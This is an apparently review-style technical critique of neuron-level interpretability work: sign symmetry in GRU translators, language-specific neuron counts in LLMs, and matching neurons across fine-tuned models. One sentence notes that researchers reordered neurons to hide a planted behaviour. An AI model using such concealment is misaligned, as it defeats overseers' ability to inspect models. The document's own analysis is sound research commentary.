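| Direct | 0.52 (0.201) | 0.05 (0.232) | −0.50 (0.226) |
| One step | 3.01 (0.213) | 2.20 (0.226) | 1.97 (0.218) |
| Joint | −0.16 (0.088) | −0.28 (0.090) | −0.34 (0.046) |
| Sequential | 3.01 (0.213) | −1.42 (0.206) | 1.98 (0.231) |

For German, the totals and the scores put the networks in the same order. For French, the joint network has a higher total than the sequential one but less than half its BLEU. For Spanish, the joint network also has a higher total than the direct network, which translates about five times as well by BLEU. One-step training raised the total over direct training for both French and Spanish, and lowered BLEU for both. (Saxena's discussion describes the one-step French network as an improvement, which the scores contradict.)

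The totals have some predictive value. Of the 15 pairs of networks for the same language, 11 are in the same order by total and by BLEU. Saxena concludes that performance falls whenever negative knowledge grows more than positive knowledge, but the Spanish results show that it can also fall when positive knowledge grows more. For Spanish, joint training increased the positive sum by 91% and the negative sum by 85% compared with direct training, and translation quality collapsed.

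Saxena writes in an early chapter that the more negative an activation is, the more it harms translation. But in a later footnote, Saxena denies claiming that negative knowledge lowers performance or that positive knowledge raises it, and says the interpretations rest on the scores, plots and sample translations together.

### Why the sign means nothing

A mathematical argument settles the matter without any translation scores. GRU activations come from the function tanh, which is odd: reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. For a neuron with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight v,

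v × tanh(wx + b) = (−v) × tanh(−wx − b).

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.46 and its outgoing weight is 2, so it contributes 0.92 to the next layer. If both signs flip, to −0.46 and −2, it still contributes 0.92. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this sign flip among the known ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020) uses it as an introductory example.

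In a recurrent network, a neuron's activation also feeds back into the layer at the next token, so reversing its sign requires changing more weights. In the early 1990s, Albertini and Sontag proved in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* that, under mild conditions, the behaviour of a plain recurrent network with odd activation functions determines its weights except for such sign reversals and the order of the neurons. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024) mention the sign reversal in a study of LSTMs, *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*.

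A GRU also has gates, which control how much of the old activation a neuron keeps. The flip works there too:

1. Reverse the weights and biases that produce the neuron's new candidate value.
2. Reverse every weight through which something else reads the neuron, including the other neurons, all the gates, the attention mechanism and the decoder.
3. Leave the neuron's candidate connection to itself alone, because the first two steps reverse it twice.

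If the neuron starts each sentence at zero, its activation on every token is now the negative of what it was before, and every translation stays the same.

Flipping all the neurons with negative totals in the joint German network raises its overall knowledge from −0.16 million to 37.1 million, while its BLEU stays at 0.088. The same operation gives the direct network 19.9 million and the sequential network 26.6 million, so the joint network has the most overall knowledge despite being the worst translator. Flipping the neurons with positive totals instead would give it the least.

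Training normally starts from random weights spread evenly around zero, so a neuron is equally likely to end up in either version. The overall total is then a sum of 512 numbers with random signs. If these numbers were all the same size in the sequential German network, their total would typically be about 1.2 million above or below zero. The overall totals for the four ways of training are mostly of this order of magnitude, ranging from −1.42 million to 3.01 million.

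A neuron in a fine-tuned network inherits its sign from the earlier checkpoint, so a reversal between the two is a real change in that neuron, but not a loss of knowledge. The direct networks did not start from the copying network, so there is no reason to expect their signs to match those of the other networks.

Ignoring the signs makes the total immune to sign flips, but the joint network then has the highest total in all three languages, at 37 to 39 million against 20 to 29 million for the rest. Other changes that preserve a network's function can also alter unsigned totals. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and found that a broad class of such changes reduces to adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons' responses. With ReLU, the function that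 turns negative sums into zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activations without changing the output. A neuron with outgoing weights of zero adds to the total but has no effect on the output. Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which choosing the smallest weights that compute a function removes the ambiguity, so that responses count in proportion to what they contribute. Nobody had applied such a rule to the translation networks.

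### Removing neurons along the chain

Saxena also tested whether removing neurons would help the chain, as removing the avoided neurons had helped the film-review classifier. After each stage, Saxena set the weights of selected neurons to zero before training on the next language. One rule selected "dead" neurons, those that were never the most active in their layer on any token. Two others selected the neurons with the highest or lowest total activation M(j).

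| Neurons removed | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.231 |
| Dead | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.087 |
| 5 most active | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| 25 most active | 0.192 | 0.215 | 0.146 |
| 51 most active | 0.110 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| 5 least active | 0.192 | 0.184 | 0.198 |
| 25 least active | 0.194 | 0.198 | 0.164 |
| 51 least active | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.143 |

Removing dead neurons cost German three quarters of its score. Saxena's explanation is that the film-review task had two possible answers, while a translator chooses each word from a whole vocabulary and so needs more of its neurons. A layer of 512 also has less to spare than one of 1,500. Both points are plausible, but the thesis's own illustration of the method suggests that many of these neurons were never dead. It uses seven neurons and the sentence "What is your name?" (the last two columns add up each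 row with and without the minus signs):

| Neuron | What | is | your | name | ? | Signed total | Unsigned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | −0.452 | 0.985 | −0.147 | 0.777 | 1.288 | 2.486 |
| 2 | 0.589 | 0.785 | 0.111 | 0.146 | −0.438 | 1.193 | 2.069 |
| 3 | −0.268 | 0.356 | 0.365 | 0.658 | −0.999 | 0.112 | 2.646 |
| 4 | 0.752 | −0.215 | −0.753 | 0.356 | 0.426 | 0.566 | 2.502 |
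| 5 | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.159 | 0.741 | 0.476 | 3.027 | 3.027 |
| 6 | −0.856 | 0.325 | 0.789 | 0.856 | −0.624 | 0.490 | 3.450 |
| 7 | 0.523 | −0.999 | 0.963 | 0.321 | 0.612 | 1.420 | 3.418 |

Neuron 7 counts as dead, although its activation reaches 0.963 on "your" and −0.999 on "is". Neuron 1 has a slightly higher activation on "your", and the rule as applied ignores negative values, which rules out neuron 7 on "is". In the text, however, Saxena defines the most active neuron by magnitude. By that definition, neuron 7 would be the most active on "is" and would not count as dead.

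When Saxena ranks the same neurons by signed total, neuron 7 becomes one of the two most active, and neurons 3 and 6 are the two least active. Neuron 6 has the largest unsigned total of all seven, but its positive and negative activations mostly cancel out. A neuron that responds strongly in both directions may well be more useful for telling words apart than one whose activation stays high throughout, so it is not surprising that removing the "least active" neurons also did damage.

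Removing the 51 most active neurons did far more harm than removing the 51 least active, so the ranking was somewhat informative. Only one pruned network beat its unpruned counterpart, the French one with the 25 most active neurons removed. Saxena suggests that this pruning erased German-specific knowledge that had been interfering with French. That is consistent with the score of 0.226 for French without any German training. But it is one improvement among 18 scores from these two rankings, with no repeated runs and no random removals for comparison.

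### Neurons that changed most and least

In the last set of experiments, Saxena looked at individual neurons. For each neuron, Saxena took the average activation for each distinct word and added up these averages. Hellinger distance can't handle negative values, so Saxena instead subtracted each neuron's total before a training stage from its total after it, and picked out the neurons that had changed most and least.

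| Stage | Neuron | Label | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 322 | most changed | 1,128.8 | −3.4 |
| English to German | 65 | least changed | −3,465.3 | 3,854.3 |
| German to French | 135 | most changed | 588.2 | 0.05 |
| German to French | 449 | least changed | 3,965.5 | 2,287.1 |
| French to Spanish | 135 | most changed | 272.6 | 0.05 |
| French to Spanish | 168 | least changed | 2,893.8 | −2,198.6 |

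At every stage, the activation of the neuron labelled "least changed" changed more than that of the neuron labelled "most changed", about 6 times as much for German, 3 times for French and 19 times for Spanish. The activations of the "most changed" neurons all ended near zero, so the ranking may have measured something other than the change in activation.

Some records also appear to be mixed up. Neuron 135's total after French training is 0.05 in one table and 272.6 in the next, though both should describe the same network. The five words that activate neuron 322 most strongly after German training ("racing", "profit", "raccoon", "trace" and "nessie") are also the ones that activate neuron 65 most strongly before it.

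All these words are English because the encoder receives only English text. "German knowledge" here means how an encoder paired with a German-producing decoder responds to English words. Saxena judges whether a neuron has generalised by the length of its word list, as in TX-Ray, but counts every word with a positive activation. Neuron 65's list grew from 1,901 words to 8,979, but its total activation also went from strongly negative to strongly positive. Reversing the sign of its activations would by itself turn a short list into a long one, by replacing the words on it with nearly all the others.

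If the encoder was frozen, with fixed weights and fixed word embeddings, the same sentence would always produce the same activations, so any new preference would have to come from new test sentences. The test sentences did vary, and the joint network's unsigned total differs by about 6% between the German and French test sets even though it has only one encoder.

The text can't explain why the one-step and sequential French networks had different totals, 2.20 million and −1.42 million. Both should have had the copying network's encoder, and they processed the same English test sentences, so their totals should have matched. Something in or before the encoder must have kept learning. The embeddings may have stayed trainable, in which case a neuron's preferences could shift without any change to its own weights. Or "freezing" may have meant keeping an untouched copy of the old network while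 a second copy continued training, in which case German training could have influenced French after all.

Saxena interprets a large drop in both a neuron's total and its word list as catastrophic forgetting, and attributes smaller drops to knowledge moving to other neurons. But each language's score comes from the network saved at that language's stage of training, so the scores can't show forgetting. One could test for it directly by connecting the German decoder to the encoder from after Spanish training and translating the German test set again.

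## Neurons shared between languages, before and after multilingual training

Saxena's totals failed because the sign of an activation is arbitrary in a network built on tanh. Researchers who study language in transformers usually count how often a neuron is active instead of adding up its activations. A neuron's activation rate in a language is the share of that language's tokens on which its activation is above zero. A threshold of zero makes some sense in a transformer because the activation functions shrink negative inputs to almost nothing and let positive ones through.

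### A score for language-specific neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, turned these rates into a score called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. Let r(k) be a neuron's activation rate in language k. Dividing each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates gives shares s(k) that add up to 1, and the score is their entropy:

LAPE = −Σ s(k) × log s(k).

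The score is low when one language dominates and highest when all the rates are equal. Here are two invented neurons and three languages, with natural logarithms:

| | French | Spanish | Japanese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, rate | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.04 | |
| Neuron A, share | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Neuron B, rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Neuron B, share | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

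With three languages the maximum is log 3, or 1.10, so neuron B looks almost indifferent to language.

Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They also required a high activation rate in at least one language, because a neuron with rates of 0.018, 0.001 and 0.001 has the same score as neuron A even though it rarely activates. The threshold was the 95th percentile of all activation rates in the model, which was 0.515 in the largest LLaMA-2. They assigned each selected neuron to every language in which its rate passed the threshold.

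That model had about 23,000 neurons identified as specific to one or more of seven languages, mostly in the first and last layers. English had 836, and each of the others had roughly 5,000 to 6,000. The counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each of these neurons was assigned to about 1.5 languages on average.

### Specific, related and general neurons

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, wanted a method that would also find neurons like B, which is often active in two of the three languages. They subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest rate from the entropy:

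score = LAPE − λ × highest rate.

With λ = 2, neuron A scores −1.05, neuron B −0.15 and the nearly silent neuron 0.36, so B now ranks ahead of the silent one. The researchers set λ automatically, at a value that excludes neurons that are active in every language. They again select the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores and use the top 5% of activation rates as the threshold. A selected neuron is language-specific if it passes the threshold in one language and language-related if it passes in several but not all. A neuron that passes in all of them is general.

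They applied this to two 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had already fine-tuned on multilingual mathematics, and studied ten languages. Their further training is meant to make a model's reasoning in other languages more like its reasoning in English. The model writes several answers to the same problem in another language, such as Chinese, and a separate translation model estimates how probable each one is as a translation of the model's English answer. The answers are grouped into pairs, and training favours the more probable translation in each pair. They used 10,000 pairs for each language.

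In the run they examine most closely, they trained the Mistral-based model on Chinese and German. Accuracy is for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and the neuron counts are average changes per language:

| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Specific neurons | Related neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and German | 60.4 | 65.4 | −37 | +232 |
| Other languages | 57.2 | 63.1 | −36 | +205 |
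| All ten | 57.8 | 63.6 | | |

Before training, languages other than English averaged 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related ones. The training reduced the number of specific neurons by about 6% and increased the number of related neurons by 10% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model rely more on shared neurons and less on exclusive ones. They suggest that untrained languages improve because they share the new related neurons with the trained languages.

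The accuracy scores only weakly support that explanation. The untrained languages gained slightly more accuracy than the trained ones, even though they gained fewer new related neurons. Accuracy rose by 12.4 points in French and 12.0 in Russian, but by only 1.2 in Japanese, although Tang and colleagues had found that about a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlap. When the researchers trained on Swahili and Thai instead, French rose by 13.6 points. Training on all nine languages other than English gave an average accuracy of 62.0%, compared with 64.1% for Chinese alone. Since the gains depend so little on the training language, they may come from something more general, such as finishing the calculation or answering in the right language. Each score is based on 250 problems, so differences of a few points between languages could also be chance.

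### What the counting rules guarantee

Part of the shift from specific to related neurons follows from how the neurons are counted. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of neurons in a model, so the lowest-scoring 1% is the same size before and after. Nearly every neuron in that pool is either specific or related, so if one group grows, the other has to shrink. Zhang and colleagues treat the opposite trends as support for separating the two types, but a pool of fixed size produces them whatever the model has learned. The direction of the shift is still informative, because training could have moved neurons from related to specific instead.

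The sizes of the two changes also can't be compared directly, because a specific neuron is counted for one language, while a related neuron is counted once for every language it belongs to. Multiplying the averages by the number of languages gives a loss of 362 specific neurons and a gain of 2,104 entries in the lists of related ones. That whole gain could come from 362 new related neurons replacing the specific ones, if each belonged to about six languages, so the figures don't show that the model gained six related neurons for every specific one it lost.

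The threshold is also relative. If it is recalculated for each model, exactly 5% of all neuron-language pairs pass it, both before and after training. A general rise in activity would go unnoticed because the threshold would rise with it. A neuron can also change type while its own activations stay the same. Suppose its rates are 0.70 in French and 0.50 in Spanish. If the threshold drops from 0.51 to 0.49 because other neurons have become less active, the neuron changes from specific to related. Keeping the old threshold would avoid this, but then a small rise in every rate would turn many specific neurons into related ones.

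The published counts don't quite match the published method. A Mistral model of this size has 32 layers of 14,336 hidden neurons, and 1% of the total is about 4,590. But 613 specific neurons for each of nine languages and 46 for English add up to 5,563, not counting any related neurons. Either the selection was larger than 1% or the counting worked differently. The argument about a fixed pool applies to any fixed percentage, but how strong it is remains uncertain until the counts can be reconciled.

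### Changing the text

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the sets of neurons overlap when either the model or the text changes. To change the text, they replaced MGSM with MSVAMP, another set of mathematics problems.

| | Specific neurons | Related neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, other problems | 80.7% | 92.3% |
| Same problems, before and after training | 95.6% | 92.1% |

The paper presents these overlaps as evidence that the categories are stable. But changing the word problems replaced about 19% of the specific neurons, while training replaced only about 4%. Among related neurons, changing the problems and training had almost the same effect. If different problems can replace around 118 of a language's 613 specific neurons, a net fall of 37 is hard to attribute to what the model learned.

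This isn't a direct comparison, since replaced neurons can cancel out in a net count, and the effect of training was measured on a single set of problems. It would help to measure the untrained model on two random halves of MGSM and report the difference in each count next to the −37 and +232. The 95.6% overlap also seems inconsistent with the counts, because losing 6% of the specific neurons leaves at most 94% of the original set. The percentage may be relative to the later set or come from a different run.

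The categories are even less stable when they are based on less text. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) classified neurons separately for each test question, using only the last token of its translation into each of ten languages. In BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, almost no neuron kept the same type across all the questions of a task. BLOOMZ had a higher proportion of neurons active in all ten languages than BLOOM, the model it was fine-tuned from. This agrees with the direction that Zhang and colleagues found and doesn't depend on a fixed 1%.

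A low LAPE score may identify neurons that respond to a script rather than a language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote texts in Hindi, Chinese and other languages in the Latin alphabet and selected neurons again. The neurons for the rewritten text were mostly different from those for the original. The number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the sets much less. So a "Hindi neuron" may respond mainly to Devanagari characters, and two languages may share neurons because they share an alphabet.

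The cut at zero also loses information. A neuron whose activation is always around 1 in French and always around 3 in Japanese has an activation rate of 100% in both. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of activations, including negative ones, and measures the overlapping area of two languages' distributions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method found English neurons whose removal hurt the model's performance in English, which neither LAPE nor the method of Zhang and colleagues had done. The small number of English neurons in both earlier studies may therefore be due more to the cut at zero than to English itself.

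### When the second language arrives

All these models had already been trained on their languages when they were measured, so the counts can't establish which language's training gave a neuron its response. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) trains small models from scratch to control when each language is introduced. Each model is a 12-layer GPT-2 trained on one of 15 first languages, with English as its second. Training lasts 64,000 steps, and English is introduced at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000. From then on, the model trains on both languages, which protects it from forgetting the first.

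Introducing English later makes the first language more dominant, but it also leaves less time to train on English. To separate these effects, the team trained other models on the same unequal amounts of text, with both languages mixed throughout. The first language then had less influence on English, both helpful and harmful, so the order of training matters as well as the amount of text in each language.

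The English grammar test uses 67,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence. Positive transfer is the share of pairs that the bilingual model gets right and an English-only model gets wrong, and negative transfer is the reverse. Behavioural transfer is the difference between the two. The English-only model has had more training in English, which inflates negative transfer whatever the bilingual model's first language.

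To find grammar neurons, the researchers took each unit's absolute activation at the last token and computed

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are its averages on acceptable and unacceptable sentences, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of sentences. They did this for each type of grammatical rule and kept the 5% of units with the highest t in each part of the network. That gives about 3,200 units, including outputs of the attention mechanism as well as hidden neurons.

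The researchers then counted the English grammar units shared by each pair of models with different first languages, which gave 105 pairs across 15 languages. They correlated these counts with the syntactic distance between the first languages, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity of two lists of grammatical properties such as word order. A top-5% rule selects 5% of the units even in an untrained network, and two random selections would share about 160 units. The researchers therefore corrected the correlation for the overlap between untrained models.

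When English was present from the start, the distance between two models' first languages had no significant rank correlation with how many units they shared for English (0.12). When English was added at step 16,000, the correlation was −0.23, meaning that models whose first languages were more alike tended to share more units for English. The correlation stayed between −0.23 and −0.26 when English was added later. In English-only models, it was −0.01.

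This is better evidence about the source of a response than a comparison of checkpoints can give, because the models differ systematically in their first language. The effect is small, though, since a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. The reported significance (p = 0.021) also seems to have been calculated as if the 105 pairs were independent, but each language occurs in 14 of them, so one unusual language can shift many points.

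The later English entered training, the fewer neurons any two models shared, even as the link with distance became clearer. Sharing therefore did not increase with dominance. The team attributes the drop to the models' weaker English.

Issam and colleagues also put a first-language translation before each English sentence. With the translation, the correlation between distance and overlap reached −0.37 for the latest entry. But the translation moved most of the grammar units from the middle layers to layers 10 and 11. Because the weights were the same in both conditions, a few words of context alone changed which units counted as grammar neurons.

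### Do related languages share more neurons?

Several studies have found that languages in the same family share more neurons than languages from different families. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports this for the models Mistral and Vicuna. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports it for neurons that move a model's internal states between a language's own region and one shared by all languages.

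Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked how languages came to share neurons during BLOOM's pretraining. They took 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", and scored how well each neuron's activation predicts that a sentence contains the concept. Then they correlated the scores between languages. The correlations were weak after 1,000 steps and much stronger after 400,000. Languages with a common script formed clusters, as the results of Verma and colleagues would suggest. The Dravidian languages of southern India were an exception, with closely aligned neurons even though each language has its own script.

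The best-known evidence on the other side also comes from the BLOOM family. Wang, Haddow and colleagues found that in the upper layers of BLOOMZ, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French. German is a poor test case because it was not among the 46 languages that BLOOM's developers chose for its training data. It is also a fairly distant relative of French, which belongs to another branch of Indo-European.

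Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, cite that finding and report similar surprises in LLaMA 3. They selected each language's most frequently active neurons and compared the activation rates of those that two languages have in common:

| Pair | LLaMA 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic and Hebrew (same family) | 0.470 | 0.671 |
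| Arabic and French | 0.479 | 0.398 |
| English and German (same family) | 0.469 | 0.540 |
| English and Chinese | 0.505 | 0.480 |
| Portuguese and Spanish (same family) | 0.838 | 0.879 |

In LLaMA 3, Arabic is slightly closer to French than to Hebrew, and English is closer to Chinese than to German. In Mistral, Arabic is closer to Hebrew, and English is closer to German. Very closely related languages score high in both models, but the order of other pairs depends on the model. Xu and colleagues think the mix of languages in the training data is the cause.

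Even within a single model, the method used to select neurons can change which pair of languages appears to share more of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure of Zhang and colleagues assigns 467 neurons to French and Spanish together and 407 to Chinese and Japanese, while comparing full distributions gives 129 and 232. The disagreement over related languages is therefore partly about which neurons to count as shared. Scripts, model and selection rule all affect the result, and few studies vary more than one of them.

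### Does overlap predict transfer?

Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, measured neuron overlap between languages in checkpoints of three small BLOOM models. For each language, they found the 50 positions in the hidden state that carry the most information about a grammatical feature such as number or gender, then counted how many of these positions each pair of languages shared. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint on English examples and tested it in other languages. Overlap with English correlated with the test scores, with coefficients between 0.53 and 0.72 depending on the model and task.

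In two of the models, however, training collapsed at one point. Overlap nearly vanished, performance in languages other than English fell to about chance, and performance in English also got worse. A collapsed checkpoint has both lower overlap and lower accuracy, so it produces a correlation even if neither affects the other. With only four to eight checkpoints per model, one such checkpoint strongly affects the result. Calculating the correlation across languages within each checkpoint that hadn't collapsed would remove this problem.

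The scores don't measure behavioural transfer either, because they have no baseline without the English training. Riemenschneider and Frank raise a related objection, that zero-shot tests can reward superficial cues such as words that two languages share.

Xu and colleagues used neuron overlap to choose a "bridge" language for translation. They had LLaMA 3 and Mistral translate single words between languages such as Indonesian and Hebrew, either directly or through a third language, the bridge. Their method, BridgeX-ICL, starts from the neurons that the source and target languages share, then picks the bridge whose own neurons depend most strongly on those shared neurons in the middle layers. The candidates were English and five other European languages.

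Always using English is the natural comparison. For the 12 pairs that don't already include English, the average gains over direct translation, in percentage points, were:

| | LLaMA 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge chosen by neurons | +9.8 | +4.1 |
| Always English | +8.9 | +5.0 |

The method chose English as the bridge for most of these pairs, so only a few pairs test it against English. In LLaMA 3, its choice changed the result for three pairs, all with Indonesian as the source, and it did better than English in all three. In Mistral, its choice changed the result for the four Indonesian pairs. It did slightly better than English on two of them and worse by a larger margin on the other two. Choosing the bridge by language family did worse than either the method or English.

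Across all 15 language pairs in LLaMA 3, the same tables give a correlation of 0.58 between the overlap of two languages and the accuracy of direct translation, much like the figures for BLOOM. Most of this correlation comes from differences between target languages. LLaMA 3 is good at Japanese, which has high overlap with the source languages, and bad at Swahili, which has little. Among pairs with the same target, the correlation is −0.22, or +0.22 if the English pairs are left out. English and Hebrew have an overlap of only 0.047, yet the model translates into Hebrew better from English (56.9%) than from Arabic (47.0%), where the overlap is ten times as high. In these data, overlap mostly reflects how good a model is at the target language and is of little use for predicting which source language will help.

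## Whether the neurons of two models can be matched one to one

Preference distributions, difference matrices and counts of language neurons all depend on how the neurons are numbered. Comparing them across training assumes that neuron 47 is the same unit before and after. If training had moved that neuron's role to neuron 112, both neurons would show a large change even though the layer as a whole still did the same things.

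### Reordering a layer

A neuron's number is only its place in a list. Suppose neuron 47 responds to negation and neuron 48 to dates. If we swap their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same sum with two of its terms in a different order. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. Like the sign flip in tanh networks, the swap changes the weights without changing the network's function.

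The same holds for the gated layers of current language models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write such a layer as

output = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)),

where x is the input, σ is the nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each neuron has one row in G, one row in U and one column in D. Moving all three to a new position leaves the output unchanged.

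Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, randomly shuffled the 8,960 hidden neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The layer's output changed by at most 0.0000095, which is rounding error. But the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the model's instruction-tuned version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002, so the two would have looked unrelated in a column-by-column comparison.

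The hidden state that passes from layer to layer can be transformed even more freely. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* lines up separately trained models with a permutation for each layer's hidden neurons and one rotation for the hidden state. A rotation mixes channels instead of just reordering them. Hidden neurons can't be mixed this way because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so mixing its inputs is not the same as mixing its outputs.

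### Where the order comes from

Ordinary training does not favor one order of neurons over another. Zhu and colleagues show that for common training methods, shuffling the random starting weights and then training gives the same network as training first and shuffling afterward. The order therefore comes from the starting weights. Two networks with separate random starts have unrelated orders, so even if each neuron in one had a perfect counterpart in the other, on average only one neuron per layer would have the same position in both.

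Fine-tuning starts with the original model's neurons in their original order. Each step adjusts a neuron's weights from their current values and never swaps two neurons. For neurons 47 and 48 to trade roles, each neuron's weights would have to drift to the other's values. This is unlikely in a short round of training but possible if training is long or aggressive.

People can also change the numbering of neurons. Petrowitsch and colleagues did so to hide a planted behaviour. Pruning can change the numbering as a side effect, because removing neurons renumbers those that remain.

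### Finding each neuron's partner

A researcher can look for each neuron's closest counterpart instead of assuming that neurons with the same number match. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) describes a standard procedure from 2015. The researcher runs the same text through both layers, correlates every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. An established algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility.

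Here are invented correlations for a layer of three neurons:

| | Old neuron 1 | Old neuron 2 | Old neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New neuron 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| New neuron 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| New neuron 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Keeping every neuron in place gives a total correlation of 1.4, while swapping the first two gives 1.9, so the procedure swaps them, even though new neuron 1 resembles old neuron 1 more than any other old neuron. New neuron 3 is matched with old neuron 3 only because every neuron must have a match, and a correlation of 0.3 is little evidence that its role survived. Reports of a pairing should therefore include its correlations.

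*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* matches neurons in gated layers by their weights instead of by correlation. This needs no text, but it can miss pairs of neurons that do the same job with different weights.

### Evidence from before 2025

In *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021) correlated every neuron after fine-tuning with every neuron before fine-tuning. Their network was an LSTM with 200 units, pretrained on news and fine-tuned on social media posts to label parts of speech, phrases or names. The diagonal of the correlation matrix, which compares each neuron with itself before and after fine-tuning, stood out brightly in all three tasks. The fine-tuning sets had only about 11,000 to 63,000 tokens, so the neurons had little opportunity to change.

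A neuron could keep its position and still change what it responded to. One neuron responded to proper nouns such as "George" and "Washington" before fine-tuning, and to capitalised words in general, including "Man" and "Father", afterwards.

Longer or less constrained training can weaken the diagonal. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, fine-tuned an image network with a penalty on moving away from its pretrained weights:

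penalty = (α/2) × Σ (w − w₀)²,

where w is a weight's current value, w₀ its pretrained value and α the strength of the penalty. For each neuron they computed R², the share of the variation in its new activations that its old activations predict. On a task of recognising dog breeds, R² was close to 1 in the first layers and still around 0.6 in the deepest. With the usual penalty, which pulls weights toward zero, some neurons had already changed markedly in the first layers, and R² was quite low in the deepest.

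The network that stayed closer to its starting point was also more accurate on dog breeds (85.1% versus 81.4%) and lost less accuracy on its original task (4.7 points versus 14.1). But a neuron can have a low R² either because it took on a new role or because it swapped roles with a neighbour.

To separate the two, Li, Grandvalet and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport*, paired neurons from before and after training using optimal transport, the least-movement calculation behind the Wasserstein metric. It chooses the pairs that minimize the total distance between the neurons' activations. They then measured what share of neurons were paired with the same neuron from before training. They used five image tasks and the penalty that keeps weights near their pretrained values.

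For dog breeds, which were already among the categories in the pretraining data, neurons at every depth matched the neuron with the same number in the other model. For bird species, a few matched a neuron with a different number. For food, cars and aircraft, some neurons at every depth did so, and the share that still matched by number tended to fall with depth. This is the best early evidence against assuming that neurons with the same number correspond.

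However, some of those exchanges may be artefacts of the distance measure. Suppose training doubles neuron 1's activations on three images from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 4, 6), so that it responds in the same proportions as before but twice as strongly. If neuron 2's activations were (2, 4, 5) before training, neuron 1 is now at a distance of 3.7 from its old self and only 1 from the old neuron 2, and the two appear to have traded roles. Neurons with nearly identical responses can also change partners with almost no effect on the total distance. Repeating the measurement on two halves of the images would help to identify such noise.

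By 2020, some tools no longer assumed that each neuron in a fine-tuned network matched the neuron in the same position in the original. *A Visual Analytics Framework for Explaining and Diagnosing Transfer Learning Processes* (Ma, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that lists, for each neuron in a fine-tuned image network, the five most similar neurons in the original, whatever their positions.

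### Tests on language models

Zhu and colleagues use neuron matching to test statistically whether two language models share an origin. They pair the neurons of corresponding layers by cosine similarity, then compute the rank correlation between the neurons' numbers and their partners' numbers. If the models were initialized randomly and separately, the pairing is random and the correlation is close to zero. If one model descends from the other, most neurons should be paired with the neuron of the same number.

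The researchers applied tests of this kind to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, 12 of which were fine-tuned from Llama 2 itself. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the fine-tuned models, Llemma, kept the original order of its neurons even after training on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

The test can give a significant result even when most neurons have changed position. In a layer of 11,000 neurons, if 5% kept their positions and the rest were shuffled at random, the rank correlation would be about 0.05. A value that high has less than a one in ten million probability of arising by chance. The test is therefore very good at detecting a common origin, but studying single neurons requires knowing what share of them kept their positions.

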